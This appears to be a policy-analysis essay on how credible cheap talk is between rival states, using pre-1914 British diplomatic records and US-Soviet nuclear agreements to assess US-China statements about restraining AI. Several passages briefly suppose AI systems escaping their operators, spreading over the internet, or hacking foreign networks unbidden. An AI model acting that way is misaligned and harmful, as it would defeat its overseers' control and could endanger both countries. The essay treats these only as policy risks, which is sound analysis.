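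A second dataset is better suited to the question because it starts from the statements. Trager's *Demands, Offers, and Assurances Dataset* (2017) covers every security-related proposal or assurance that one of the other great powers made to a great power and that the Print noted between 1900 and the outbreak of war in 1914. The coders classed a proposal as a demand if it went against the known wishes of the state that received it, and otherwise as an offer. If an official drew an inference from a proposal, they graded his certainty from 1 to 3. The lowest grade went to inferences worded with "might" or "possibly", as when an official wrote that meeting Austria's wishes on one matter "might dispose her to yield on the question of Djakova". Some of the recorded inferences are therefore very tentative.

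Sartori reports that British officials generally changed their minds in the ways Trager's models predict. For example, they learned more from a weaker state's threat than from a stronger one's, since the weaker state risks more by making it. They also learned from a state's approaches to third parties. A government that seeks friends before a likely war reveals that it expects one, and the government it approaches can exploit its predicament. A state that asked its rival for help with AI systems it couldn't control would be believable because the rival could likewise exploit its predicament.

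In Trager's case from 1876, Germany privately told Russia that it couldn't guarantee it would stay neutral. Bismarck was convinced that his envoy's words to the Tsar had produced a "new situation" in Europe, according to *Can Adversaries Communicate?* (2017), the book's opening chapter. Soon afterwards, Germany allied with Austria, which it had fought a decade before the crisis. Bismarck's opinion is good evidence that he thought the words mattered, but weaker evidence of what the Tsar would have believed without them.

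### How much a government demands

In 1859, Austria wanted its neighbour Piedmont to disarm. Under a proposed compromise, Austria would also pull its troops back from the border. Austria refused this through private channels, and the British ambassador, Lord Loftus, wrote that he had "not the smallest hope" of Austrian agreement. Trager thinks Loftus reasoned that Piedmont would have accepted the compromise much more readily than the full demand, so Austria would refuse the compromise only if it was prepared to fight for the full demand.

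An invented example shows when this reasoning works. A speaker gets 100 if its rival concedes everything, 50 if it concedes half, and 0 if it concedes nothing. The rival agrees 80% of the time when the speaker requests half and 30% of the time when the speaker demands everything. Otherwise it concedes nothing. The speaker can then go to war.

| Speaker | Expects from asking for half | Expects from demanding everything |
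|---|---|---|
| Would never fight | 40 | 30 |
| Would fight if it got nothing (war is worth 10) | 42 | 37 |
| Would fight even if it got half (war is worth 60) | 60 | 72 |

Only the third speaker demands everything, so the rival can be certain the demand is serious. A request for half makes the speaker look weaker. If the three kinds of speaker were equally common, hearing that request should raise the rival's estimate of the chance that the speaker would never fight from 33% to 50%. The first two speakers accept looking weaker because a bigger demand would more often leave them with nothing. But if the rival granted demands for everything half the time, all three would demand everything, and the rival would learn nothing from the demand.

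Trager found both kinds of inference in the British documents. At a 1906 conference on Morocco, Germany risked breaking up the talks by insisting that France give up control of the Moroccan police. The British and Russians concluded that Germany was more likely to hold out for its full demand. In 1912, Austria softened its position on the Sanjak of Novibazar, a strip of land in the Balkans, and the British ambassador in Vienna guessed that it would barter away all its claims there. During the Franco-Prussian War, after Prussia had captured Napoleon III, the French asked foreign governments to arrange peace talks and listed some concessions. The British ambassador concluded that they would in fact "yield almost anything" except territory.

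The Moroccan case also shows that officials could draw the wrong inference from a demand. Germany later made concessions on the police. The British delegate thought this was probably because his Russian colleague had hinted that the conference might disperse if Germany stayed silent. If he was right, a costless remark outweighed whatever commitment Germany's firm stance had created.

Trager picked these cases to illustrate the mechanism, so they don't show how often officials dismissed a high demand. One of them is close to a promise of restraint. In 1913, Russia urged Bulgaria, nominally its ally, to cede the fortress of Silistra to Romania, and the British concluded that Russia wanted to prevent a wider war "almost at any price". The advice was only words, but Russia would have had less reason to ask an ally to give something up if it had wanted war.

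Concessions are riskier for a government that wants to look firm. If Washington offered to limit one military use of AI, Beijing might take the offer as a sign of caution or of willingness to settle for less elsewhere.

### The reviewers' objections

The reviewers in Maddux and colleagues' roundtable all admire the book, and their doubts are mostly about what the documents can prove. Sartori notes that officials write memoranda to win arguments, to make their own embassy look good or to make a particular country look bad. They may also be in a hurry, and may not know why they reached a conclusion. Foreign Office staff probably write more about what they hear through diplomatic channels, while soldiers write about military matters, so applying the same coding rules to War Office files might have produced a much smaller share for diplomacy.

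Todd Hall adds that officials can record only the signals they noticed. A prejudice shared by the writers and readers of these dispatches could determine which remarks counted as evidence, and the coding would not show it. Trager partly anticipated this objection in the book, arguing that stated reasons matter because officials need them to "carry the day in arguments among decision makers". This is a fair defence if the question is what moved policy, but it doesn't establish what any one official privately believed. In his reply, Trager grants that stated reasons may be rationalizations and leaves the problem to later research.

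Brian Rathbun asks why an outrageous demand should stop a rational government from negotiating, when it could ignore the demand and make a counter-offer. He thinks high demands are risky because people take offence, and that Trager's theory works only because everyone knows this. Trager answers that calm governments would often behave the same way. If a rival threatens war unless a state gives up its nuclear programme, offering some conventional weapons instead would weaken the state without preventing the war. The state would do better to find a protector or strike first. Trager concedes that his models depend on both sides having certain expectations about each other, which may have to come from history, culture or known emotional habits.

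This concession matters for applying the findings today. Hall describes European diplomacy before 1914 as a game whose players understood each other's aims and rules, and he notes that the Bolsheviks at first did not accept the game. A British ambassador knew roughly what a refusal from Vienna meant because he and his predecessors had heard many. American and Chinese officials have had far less practice interpreting each other's statements about AI.

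Marcus Holmes distinguishes resolve from intention. Austria showed that it wouldn't back down when it rejected the compromise in 1859, but it might still have looked for allies or linked the dispute to another issue instead of fighting. Austria did invade Piedmont that spring, so the distinction made little difference, but it matters more over longer periods. Holmes observes that most of Trager's cases concern what a state would do within days, weeks or months, and that a state's intentions may change later. A promise to restrain AI development would have to hold for years, possibly under a different leader.

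### Words and deeds in the Berlin crisis

From 1958, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev pressed the Western powers to leave West Berlin. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) used more than 18,000 declassified documents from the resulting crisis to compare material acts, public statements and private statements. They found that material acts shaped policymakers' perceptions more than any diplomatic communication did, and that private statements, though supposedly costless, were a more precise channel than public ones.

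The first finding does not necessarily contradict Trager's, because the two studies measured different things. Trager counted the conclusions officials drew, and governments talk far more often than they move troops. Suppose 50 remarks each shifted an official's estimate by 1 percentage point and two troop movements each shifted it by 20. The remarks would account for nearly all the inferences, but the troop movements would have nearly as much total effect. The studies also cover different countries and periods. It seems reasonable to conclude that diplomacy is a frequent source of information and that a single act usually counts for more than a single statement.

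The second finding is awkward for the theory of audience costs, which implies that public threats are more credible than private ones. Katagiri and Min observe that policymakers receive so much information that they struggle to pick out the real signals. A leader may give dozens of speeches, many of them for voters or allies, while a private message has one recipient and usually one purpose.

"Precise" here seems to mean that the message is easier to separate from noise, not that its wording is exact. The finding therefore only indirectly supports the idea that leaders speak vaguely in public because several audiences are listening. But it is a reason not to dismiss a private assurance about AI simply because nobody else heard it.

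Different readers in the same government may react to different evidence. A president who has spent hours with a rival leader may rely on his impression of that leader, while an intelligence service that tracks weapons may give more weight to what the rival state is building. Either might also learn from acts that leave military strength unchanged, such as joining an organization with binding rules. A statement about human control could convince a president but not his intelligence analysts, and a researcher who read only the president's files or only the analysts' would miss the difference.

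### Threats leave more traces than promises

Archival records also cover some statements better than others. Governments may never release the most sensitive exchanges, which could include those that changed the most minds. The coders of the Confidential Print relied on published collections whose editors had selected documents for their substantive importance, so remarks that nobody thought worth discussing were less likely to be included. The first gap would make diplomacy look less influential than it was and the second would make it look more influential, but we don't know which gap is larger.

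A more serious difficulty in applying this evidence to AI restraint is that most of it concerns demands and threats. Trager also coded assurances and examined what reassured British officials. But none of the four mechanisms that Hall lists from the book explains why a rival should believe a promise to hold back. Those mechanisms are the scope of a demand, the risk of a breach with the listener, support for a protégé that might start a war, and an approach to another state.

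Threats and promises also give listeners different reasons to act. Suppose a government prepares for war whenever it thinks an attack is at least 20% likely. If a threat raises its estimate from 10% to 30%, it issues orders and officials write worried memoranda. A promise that lowers its estimate from 60% to 40% changes its belief just as much, but the preparations continue and officials may see nothing to report. Historians could therefore find many believed threats and few believed promises even if both had changed beliefs equally.

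Promises may still be harder to believe, and in at least one case even a gesture that hurt the leader who made it failed to reassure the other side. Anwar Sadat, the president of Egypt, visited Israel in 1977. Holmes recounts that Sadat lost his foreign minister and Egypt lost its place in the Arab League over the visit, and that extremists angry about the resulting peace deal later killed Sadat. Israeli defence officials worried that the visit was a trick, and the prime minister, Menachem Begin, remained unconvinced that Sadat wanted peace.

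## Nuclear statements between rivals who both feared war

By the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other. Both feared nuclear war but kept competing for weapons, allies and influence. Their rivalry is probably the closest precedent for two AI powers with a common fear. It also provides evidence about promises of restraint, which the British archives mostly lack.

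| Text | Form | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1971, on accidental nuclear war | Formal agreement | Immediate notice of a possible accidental detonation or of unidentified objects on warning systems; advance notice of missile launches towards the other country |
| 1973, on preventing nuclear war | Formal agreement | Act so as to avoid confrontations; consult urgently if nuclear war threatens |
| 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev | Joint statement | "A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" |
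| 1988, on missile launches | Formal agreement | At least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the date, launch area and impact area |
| January 2022, five nuclear states | Joint statement | Repeats the 1985 sentence |

The three formal agreements were binding in international law, so they weren't strictly cheap talk. But the 1973 agreement provided for no inspections or penalties, and its wording makes a breach hard to establish, so it is closer to the two joint statements than its legal form suggests.

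### Detailed rules about accidents

Even with elaborate precautions, a malfunction, a human error, a misread incident or an unauthorized act could start a nuclear war, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971). Neither Moscow nor Washington stood to gain from such a war. If a Soviet missile had gone off by mistake, Moscow would have wanted Washington to know it was a mistake, and Washington would have wanted to know too, because retaliating would have brought on the war that both feared. In terms of the earlier illustration, where the bias is b = r/2k, the rivalry term r is almost zero and the shared stake k is enormous, so b is very small and messages can be very precise.

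The rivals' interests overlap almost completely, but a state that launched a deliberate attack might also call it an accident or a test. Notice of launches is still useful, as an invented example shows. Suppose a warning system detects a single missile on 10,000 occasions, of which 9,900 are tests and 100 are attacks. Testers give notice 99% of the time, and attackers pretend to be testing 10% of the time. Then 10 of the 9,811 announced launches are attacks, or about 0.1%, compared with 90 of the 189 unannounced ones, or about 48%.

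Once states routinely announce missile tests, a state that tests without notice frightens its rival and endangers itself, so it has a reason to give notice even if nobody enforces the rule. A fake notice would also be a poor way to deceive a rival, and more detail would make the lie easier to catch. The rival would know from the notice when and where to look, and radar would show within minutes that the missile wasn't heading for the announced area.

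The 1971 agreement was less exact about how each state should guard its own weapons. Each promised to improve its safeguards "as it deems necessary". Safeguards weren't especially hard to define, since a rule that two officers must act together to launch a missile fits in one sentence, but describing them to a rival might have helped it disable the weapons. Although the whole agreement dealt with one danger, its wording was loosest where the two states had something to hide from each other.

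The rule on launches also became stricter over time. In 1971 it covered only missiles that would fly beyond the launching state's territory towards the other country, and it set no deadline for the notice. The 1988 agreement covered every launch of the two main kinds of long-range missile and required notice at least 24 hours ahead. A 24-hour deadline would have been just as easy to define in 1971, so the better relations of the late 1980s probably explain part of the change. But negotiators in 1988 could also use definitions of the missiles agreed during years of arms control talks, and new centres in Washington and Moscow for exchanging such notices.

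### How a Soviet ban became a set of principles

The 1973 agreement began as a much clearer promise. An early Soviet draft committed the two countries "not to use nuclear weapons against each other", according to a press report on released British papers. The blogger webofevil reposted the report in *Soviets befuddled by British civil service*.

The United States didn't want to make this promise because NATO, its alliance with Western Europe, relied on the threat of American nuclear weapons to deter an attack by the larger Soviet army. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, asked the Soviet side what its proposal would mean if somebody attacked an ally. In the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he reports being told in 1972 that nuclear weapons could be used to defend allies, but not on Soviet territory. He supposed that this left the territory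 of Moscow's allies as a permitted target. As the Soviet side explained its proposed ban more exactly, it became more obvious that the two governments wanted different things.

Yet Nixon didn't want to rebuff the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Kissinger asked a British diplomat, Sir Thomas Brimelow, for help, and the National Security Archive (2021) has published Brimelow's record of their meeting in August 1972. They worked on a counter-draft in such secrecy that no American official outside the White House knew of the Soviet proposals. Kissinger could see that little in the result would appeal to Moscow except its deference to the status of the two superpowers. Brimelow advised London to make the next American message "as harmless as possible".

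The CIA's *Memorandum of Conversation* (May 1973), a White House record, contains a later Soviet draft and the reworked text, with American comments.

| Subject | Soviet draft | Reworked text |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The two countries "solemnly agree to remove the danger" | Removing the danger is "an objective of their policy" |
| How to prevent it | They "will do all that is necessary" | They "will act in such a manner as to" exclude it |
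| Force | They "will refrain from the threat or use of force" | They will "proceed from the premise that they will refrain" |

The American comments describe the first change as turning an obligation into an objective, which required less of either signatory. The Soviet draft had spoken of excluding nuclear war between the two countries, and the new text also covered nuclear war between either of them and any other country. The Americans wanted this addition because a promise limited to the two of them might look like an arrangement to run the world together, and might free Moscow to attack China.

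According to a British minute quoted in the press report, Kissinger praised a draft of Brimelow's in March 1973, saying it was "more vague" and "gave the impression of conveying more but in fact meant a great deal less". The quotation is second-hand, but it fits the changes in the drafts.

Conflicting interests produced this vagueness through bargaining over the text. The negotiators began with a clear definition and removed it, so difficulty of definition can't explain the vagueness. Washington rejected the precise promise because it didn't want to keep it and because its allies would have been alarmed to hear it. This doesn't fit Crawford and Sobel's model very well, since a precise message fails there because the listener has reason to disbelieve it.

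### One text, several explanations

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War on 22 June 1973. In *News Conference by Henry Kissinger (22 June 1973)*, Kissinger (1973) called it a formal obligation to practise restraint, but said it was closer to a declaration of principles than to "a specific set of obligations" and didn't renounce the use of nuclear weapons if war came. A reporter pointed out that the rule on force applied only in circumstances that might endanger international peace. The reporter said that Moscow presumably hadn't thought its invasion of Czechoslovakia did so, and that Washington had taken the same view of its own actions in North Vietnam. Kissinger replied that a government looking for an excuse to go to war would find one.

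According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Real Question*, Kissinger first gave the impression that the agreement was "non-binding" and later tried to explain this away, presumably because the Soviets had objected. The two governments called the agreement a "historical landmark" in their joint communiqué, quoted in the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Summit II, 1973*.

Kissinger's private explanations were more specific, and they varied with the listener. He told Brimelow that the administration could act firmly only if people saw that it was ready to work for détente, the easing of tension with Moscow, so the talks were partly a message to American voters. In May 1973, he presented the agreement to Chinese diplomats as a trap for the Soviet Union. He said it would gain time and oblige Moscow to consult Washington before any military action. If Moscow attacked without consulting Washington,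 the United States would have a legal basis for acting with others against it. He then gave them the annotated draft and said nobody knew he was doing so.

These conversations support the idea that leaders are vague in public because they are addressing several audiences, but fit less well with the idea that they are vague to avoid blame. According to the American comments, one aim was to word the agreement so that the United States could cite a Soviet breach to justify a response. Vague wording might serve this aim if a government is confident that others will accept its interpretation, but the Soviet Union could interpret the same words against the United States.

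The conclusions the Americans and British drew from the Soviet proposals were not reassuring. Brimelow noted that the second Soviet draft protected the two powers' allies but would still have left Moscow freer to act against China. Kissinger agreed with him that the Soviet Union was still trying to change the balance of power and that they should read both drafts in that light. They learned from what Moscow asked for, much as British officials before 1914 had learned from the scope of a demand. At the United Nations, Moscow also proposed a permanent ban on the use of nuclear weapons, as the U.S. Department of State's *Note From the Government of the Soviet Union* (1972) records. A government can make such a proposal partly to embarrass a rival that will refuse it, so the proposal was weak evidence of peaceful intentions.

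The Soviet side's conclusions are harder to establish from American and British papers. Brezhnev evidently didn't think he had obtained his ban, because he raised the idea of a treaty again when he met President Ford in November 1974, seventeen months after signing the vague text. In the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*, Ford asks whether the treaty would cover strategic attacks, tactical attacks or any nuclear attack, and Brezhnev answers that each side would agree not to use nuclear weapons against anyone.

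By then the agreement had been through a crisis. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Brezhnev wrote to Nixon that the Soviet Union might have to act alone if the United States wouldn't join it in enforcing a ceasefire. The White House put American forces around the world on alert before replying. The agreement required urgent consultations when nuclear war threatened. Each government could claim to have consulted, since they had been exchanging messages for weeks, and each could accuse the other of threatening force. The crisis passed, but it would be hard to show that either had kept or broken the agreement. Kissinger later wrote that it had "achieved little that was positive".

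### A sentence that everyone could repeat

Ronald Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that a nuclear war couldn't be won and must never be fought. When he and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Geneva in November 1985, they put the sentence in their joint statement. The first half warns of a danger to both countries. The second half resembles a promise but doesn't say who must refrain from what. A government could sign it and still threaten to use nuclear weapons first, as NATO did, or build more of them. The 2024 American-Chinese statement on human control of nuclear weapons is similarly short, though it concerns who decides on their use.

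Relations improved quickly after Geneva, and in 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, with inspectors to check. The Geneva statement may have reflected a change already under way rather than caused the improvement. Seeing the other side destroy missiles under inspection also gave each government much better evidence of its rival's intentions than the statement did.

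On 3 January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement repeating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and within days President Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto a special alert. Critics could reasonably call the statement worthless, although Russia hadn't broken its literal terms. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, Russia used none, and the statement allowed for nuclear weapons that "deter aggression", which each signatory could interpret in its own favour. Russia's foreign ministry reaffirmed the statement that November, while the war continued.

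The signature was not evidence about anything else. A government that planned to invade a neighbour under the protection of its nuclear weapons had as much reason to sign as one that had no such plan, so the signature was no reason to think an invasion less likely.

The 1988 agreement fared better in the same war. In February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. His foreign ministry said at the time that Russia would keep giving notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. Washington and Moscow agreed on very little by then, but neither wanted the other to mistake a missile test for an attack.

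### Shared interest or ease of definition

The five texts fit the prediction that rival states make more precise statements where they share more interests. The two detailed texts dealt mainly with accidents and misunderstandings, where the rivals' interests nearly coincided. The three vague ones dealt with the use of force or of nuclear weapons, where their interests were further apart. The timing also fits, because the agreement on accidents came eight months before the arms talks that began in 1969 produced their first substantive agreements, in May 1972. Barnaby (1972), in *SALT and the Strategic Balance*, counted 127 sessions of the talks before those first substantive agreements.

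But a missile launch is also easier to define than a threat to peace. To separate the two explanations, we can look at a few individual clauses and drafts where their predictions differ.

| | Interests close | Interests clash |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to define | Notice of missile launches: precise | Ban on using nuclear weapons: precise draft rejected |
| Hard to define | "Unexplained" incidents that "could create a risk" of nuclear war (1971): loose | "Circumstances which may endanger international peace" (1973): loose |

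In these four cases, the two governments were precise only when they shared an interest and the terms were easy to define. They did not sign the Soviet ban, although its terms were easy to define, and they did not say exactly which unexplained incidents they had to report, despite their shared interest. Four examples are too few to establish a rule.

The agreements of May 1972 are a more awkward case. They included a treaty that allowed each side two missile-defence sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each. These limits were exact even though weapons were at the centre of the contest. Satellites made this possible by letting each government count much of what the other had built, so neither had to rely on the other's word. Rivals can therefore write precise rules about contested matters when they can check compliance, but statements that can be checked in this way fall outside the definition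 of cheap talk.

This also limits what the two detailed agreements on accidents can prove. They were binding, and radar could confirm much of what the parties told each other under them. Only the statements of 1985 and 2022 were cheap talk in the strict sense, and both were vague. The nuclear record contains no equally costless statement on a subject where the rivals' interests coincided, so it can't show whether shared interest alone would have made such a statement precise.

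## How far American and Chinese interests in AI restraint overlap

An accidental nuclear war would have ruined both superpowers, so each could assume the other feared one without being told. There is less agreement about how dangerous AI is, so a government has to estimate how much its rival fears it. In the earlier illustration, where b = r/2k, a warning is informative only if the speaker's stake in the rival's safety (k) is more than twice the speaker's gain from the rival's slowdown (r).

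No government publishes either number. The best substitutes are actions that require a government to give something up and policies it writes for its own officials. Speeches to foreigners or voters are worse evidence because they are often cheap talk themselves.

### Documents that name the same dangers

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 documents collected in April 2024, including government policies, company white papers and papers announcing new models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read them line by line and labelled passages by the risk or type of policy they concerned. Two of the researchers then separately rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team left out international declarations because they wanted to know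 what each country tells its domestic audience, which makes their collection better evidence than a set of summit speeches.

One study found at least moderate overlap between the United States and China on every major category of AI risk except privacy. The overlap was strong on transparency, for example, because an American risk-management framework and a Chinese safety standard both call for users to be able to learn about the system they are using.

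The collection has about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and the researchers didn't formally measure how consistently they labelled passages. A more serious problem is that much of the American material came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded before the study appeared. The study therefore describes American policy in 2023 and 2024 better than American policy now.

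Even a perfect comparison of this kind would not measure k, because k depends on harm that crosses the border, as it might if an AI system escaped its operators and spread over the internet. If a Chinese chatbot misleads Chinese users, the United States loses very little, so a common concern about transparency mostly means that the two governments have similar problems at home. They may still benefit from sharing solutions.

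*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), by Wasil and Durgin, collects statements from both countries. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Wasil and Durgin found leaders in each country expressing concern about loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Quotations can show that somebody holds a view, but not how many others hold it or whether it would change a decision. Some of the quotations come from meetings between American and Chinese scientists, who at one meeting called on leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. That would be a real sacrifice, but mostly for the companies, not for the scientists who proposed it.

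Companies' actions are better evidence. *Frontier Safety Policies* also reports Siddiqui and colleagues' finding that American companies defined and tested for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese companies acknowledged the practice but had not systematically adopted it. Testing costs money and can delay a product. But a company may test to reassure customers or avoid regulation, so its tests are only weak evidence of its government's fears. The gap may also be closing, since *Frontier Safety Policies* cites an observation that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations have become more like American ones.

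### China's guidance at home and its plans for the world

In September 2025, two organizations under China's internet regulator released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a guide to nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that an appendix lists human control first among its principles. The appendix calls for people to keep "the final decision-making authority" at critical stages and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

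Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is aimed mainly at a domestic audience. Its sponsors released it during China's national cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, and the previous version had led to technical standards for Chinese developers. The framework does have an official English translation and calls in places for international cooperation. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the passages on loss of control are more than messaging to foreigners, because Chinese officials and companies may have to act on them.

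The framework isn't binding, though, and control over political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules. Sheehan and Singer judge that China still gives development more weight than risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric. A circuit breaker also doesn't require anyone to slow down, since a government could install one in every data centre and develop AI as fast as before. The framework is therefore fairly good evidence that some Chinese officials fear losing control of Chinese systems, but weak evidence that they would accept slower progress to prevent that.

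*The Stories We Govern By* (2025), an analysis of AI policy documents, describes Chinese policy as tied to national development plans and not framed by existential risk. The analysis appeared a month before Framework 2.0, which does discuss extreme risks, but the description still fits the plans that China addresses to other countries. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 13 articles. The only one about safety proposes risk assessments, a testing system and the sharing of information about threats. Other articles call for "bold experimentation", faster construction of data centres and fewer barriers to technology. The plan sets no limit on any AI system and doesn't mention military uses. In July 2026, China followed it with another plan for international cooperation, which covers areas including data, computing power, open-source development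 and new applications, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

These plans are cheap talk, but what they leave out is slightly informative. A government that only wanted to look cautious could easily have added a sentence about limits. China apparently preferred to look like a generous supplier of AI to developing countries, some of which might have seen a call for limits as an attempt to hold them back.

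### Two governments reject the same essay

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for the world to slow AI development and asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes the reactions. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said that all parties should work together. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook for AI. Trump said calls for his administration to slow AI down were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

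Each government objected that the proposal would help the other. The United States objected mostly to the general slowdown, which would give China time to catch up, and China objected mostly to the chip controls, which would hold it back. In the remarks KPBS reports, Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown that applied equally to everyone.

Beijing reacted much as a listener in Crawford and Sobel's model reacts to a speaker with a large bias. Amodei's essay warned of a danger to both countries but also asked for chip controls that would benefit only the United States, which gave Beijing a reason to discount the warning. Amodei doesn't speak for the American government, and he would probably have asked for the controls even if he had no fear of losing control of AI. But he might equally have had that fear too, and a Chinese official had no easy way to tell.

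In the same month, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means using a model's answers to train another one. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that distillation was common in the industry. If Chinese companies do depend on distilling American models, an American slowdown would leave them with less to learn from. China would then gain less from the slowdown than it first appears, so its r would be smaller.

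### A changing view of the danger and a fixed view of the lead

American officials have been inconsistent about how dangerous AI is. On 13 September 2026, Trump said that people were "bringing up things that won't happen" (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The next day he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). He also told a technology conference that an AI takeover was a "hoax". By November, when the Democrats had just won the midterm elections, he said he didn't "mind guardrails" and was willing to work with them on the issue (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*).

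The election seems a more likely reason for the change than any new fear, so neither the hoax remark nor the later offer provides much evidence about k.

The administration hardly changed its position on keeping America's lead in AI. In June the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". In the November interview he accepted guardrails but ruled out any that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*).

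These remarks are costless too, and a president has reasons to sound competitive in front of voters and investors. But the export controls on chips support the remarks, because the controls cost American companies sales. The evidence for a large American r is better than the evidence for a large American k.

Bessent's speech of 10 November is a useful comparison because he gave it to a society that promotes relations with China, a week before he was due to travel there. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he spoke of shared risks and of keeping human judgment "firmly in command". Any official would say that to such an audience. He also said that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", which was less welcome and so somewhat more believable.

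Trump's claim that China has no guardrails is wrong if it means that China has no binding AI rules. It is closer to the truth about loss of control, where the main Chinese text is non-binding guidance. If he believes the claim, he starts from a low estimate of Chinese caution, so China will find it harder to reassure him with promises.

The rest of the American government may not share the president's view. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but not if they meant losing the American lead. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted to slow development down. A Chinese analyst who treated the president's remarks as settled American policy could be wrong within a few years.

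### Five different fears

"Fear of uncontrolled AI" covers several fears, and the two governments' interests overlap much more on some than on others.

| Fear | Do interests overlap? | Evidence beyond costless statements |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Partly | Companies pay for tests; Chinese guidance may become binding |
| Misuse by third parties | On the danger, but less on the remedy | Companies pay for tests |
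| Accidental escalation | Largely | Neither side could gain from an accidental war |
| Military autonomy | Little | Hardly any |
| Falling behind | No | American chip controls |

**Loss of control.** Amodei predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. If anything like that is possible, an accident in either country could badly hurt the other, and k is large whether or not the governments realize it. But a government's statements depend on what it believes, and there is little sign that either government has based its policy on the danger of an accident in the other's laboratories. Framework 2.0 is mainly about systems used in China, and American officials talk more about Chinese success than about Chinese accidents.

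**Misuse by third parties.** Framework 2.0 warns that terrorists could use AI systems to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advises developers to keep sensitive material out of training data. Neither government would benefit if terrorists got such help. Agreement would be harder on models that anyone can download and modify. The framework warns that these make it easier for criminals to train malicious models, but it proposes only stronger assessment of security flaws, and China's international plans promote open-source AI. Chinese companies also compete partly by releasing open models. If the United States asked China to restrict them because of terrorism, China would reasonably suspect a commercial motive, even if the danger was real.

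Neither government wants a war to start by accident because an AI system misread an exercise as an attack, or broke into a foreign network that nobody had told it to enter. We can infer this from their incentives without trusting anything they say. Bessent said one purpose of the new talks was to avoid "a misunderstanding between our two systems". The precedent of missile launch notices suggests that notices of AI incidents could be fairly precise. But they would be harder to check than a missile's path, because a state that had deliberately hacked its rival could blame a malfunctioning AI system, and the rival might have no quick way to prove otherwise.

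In September 2025 China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the UN Security Council that the world must prevent lethal weapons "that operate without human intervention", according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Both phrases sound cautious but leave an army wide discretion. Each side would gain if the other's weapons had to wait for a human decision and its own did not, so a state has a reason to recommend such a rule whether or not it means to follow it. Ma was also addressing several audiences, since in the same speech he criticized protectionism and the gap between rich and poor countries.

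The fear of falling behind divides the two sides, because whatever eases it for one worsens it for the other. Washington wants to keep its lead, and a senior Chinese security official has accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. This fear accounts for most of r, and it also affects the other four fears whenever a safety measure would slow one side more than the other.

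So the bias depends on what a government asks its rival to do. The rival has little reason to suspect a hidden motive behind a request to report an escaped AI system. But a request to stop training larger models would help the government making it even if the models were harmless. Neither government's own policy suggests that its k is more than twice its r on that subject.

### When fear speeds up the race

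A state that fears AI may hurry to develop it if it believes the technology is safe only in its own hands. Trump made a similar connection in September when he said that winning would help to address the risks. The argument for shared restraint assumes instead that a more frightened state is readier to hold back.

An invented example shows how much depends on this belief. Suppose being first to build very advanced AI is worth 10. If both states race, or both hold back, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one races, its chance is 90%. The risk of a disastrous accident is 5% when both hold back. If either races, the risk depends on which state is first. The table shows how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before it does better by holding back too.

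| Accident risk if own side is first; if rival is first | Accident costs 10 | Accident costs 100 | Accident costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%; 20% | Always races | 27% | 3% |
| 10%; 30% | Always races | 80% | 56% |
| 0%; 40% | Always races | Always races | Always races |

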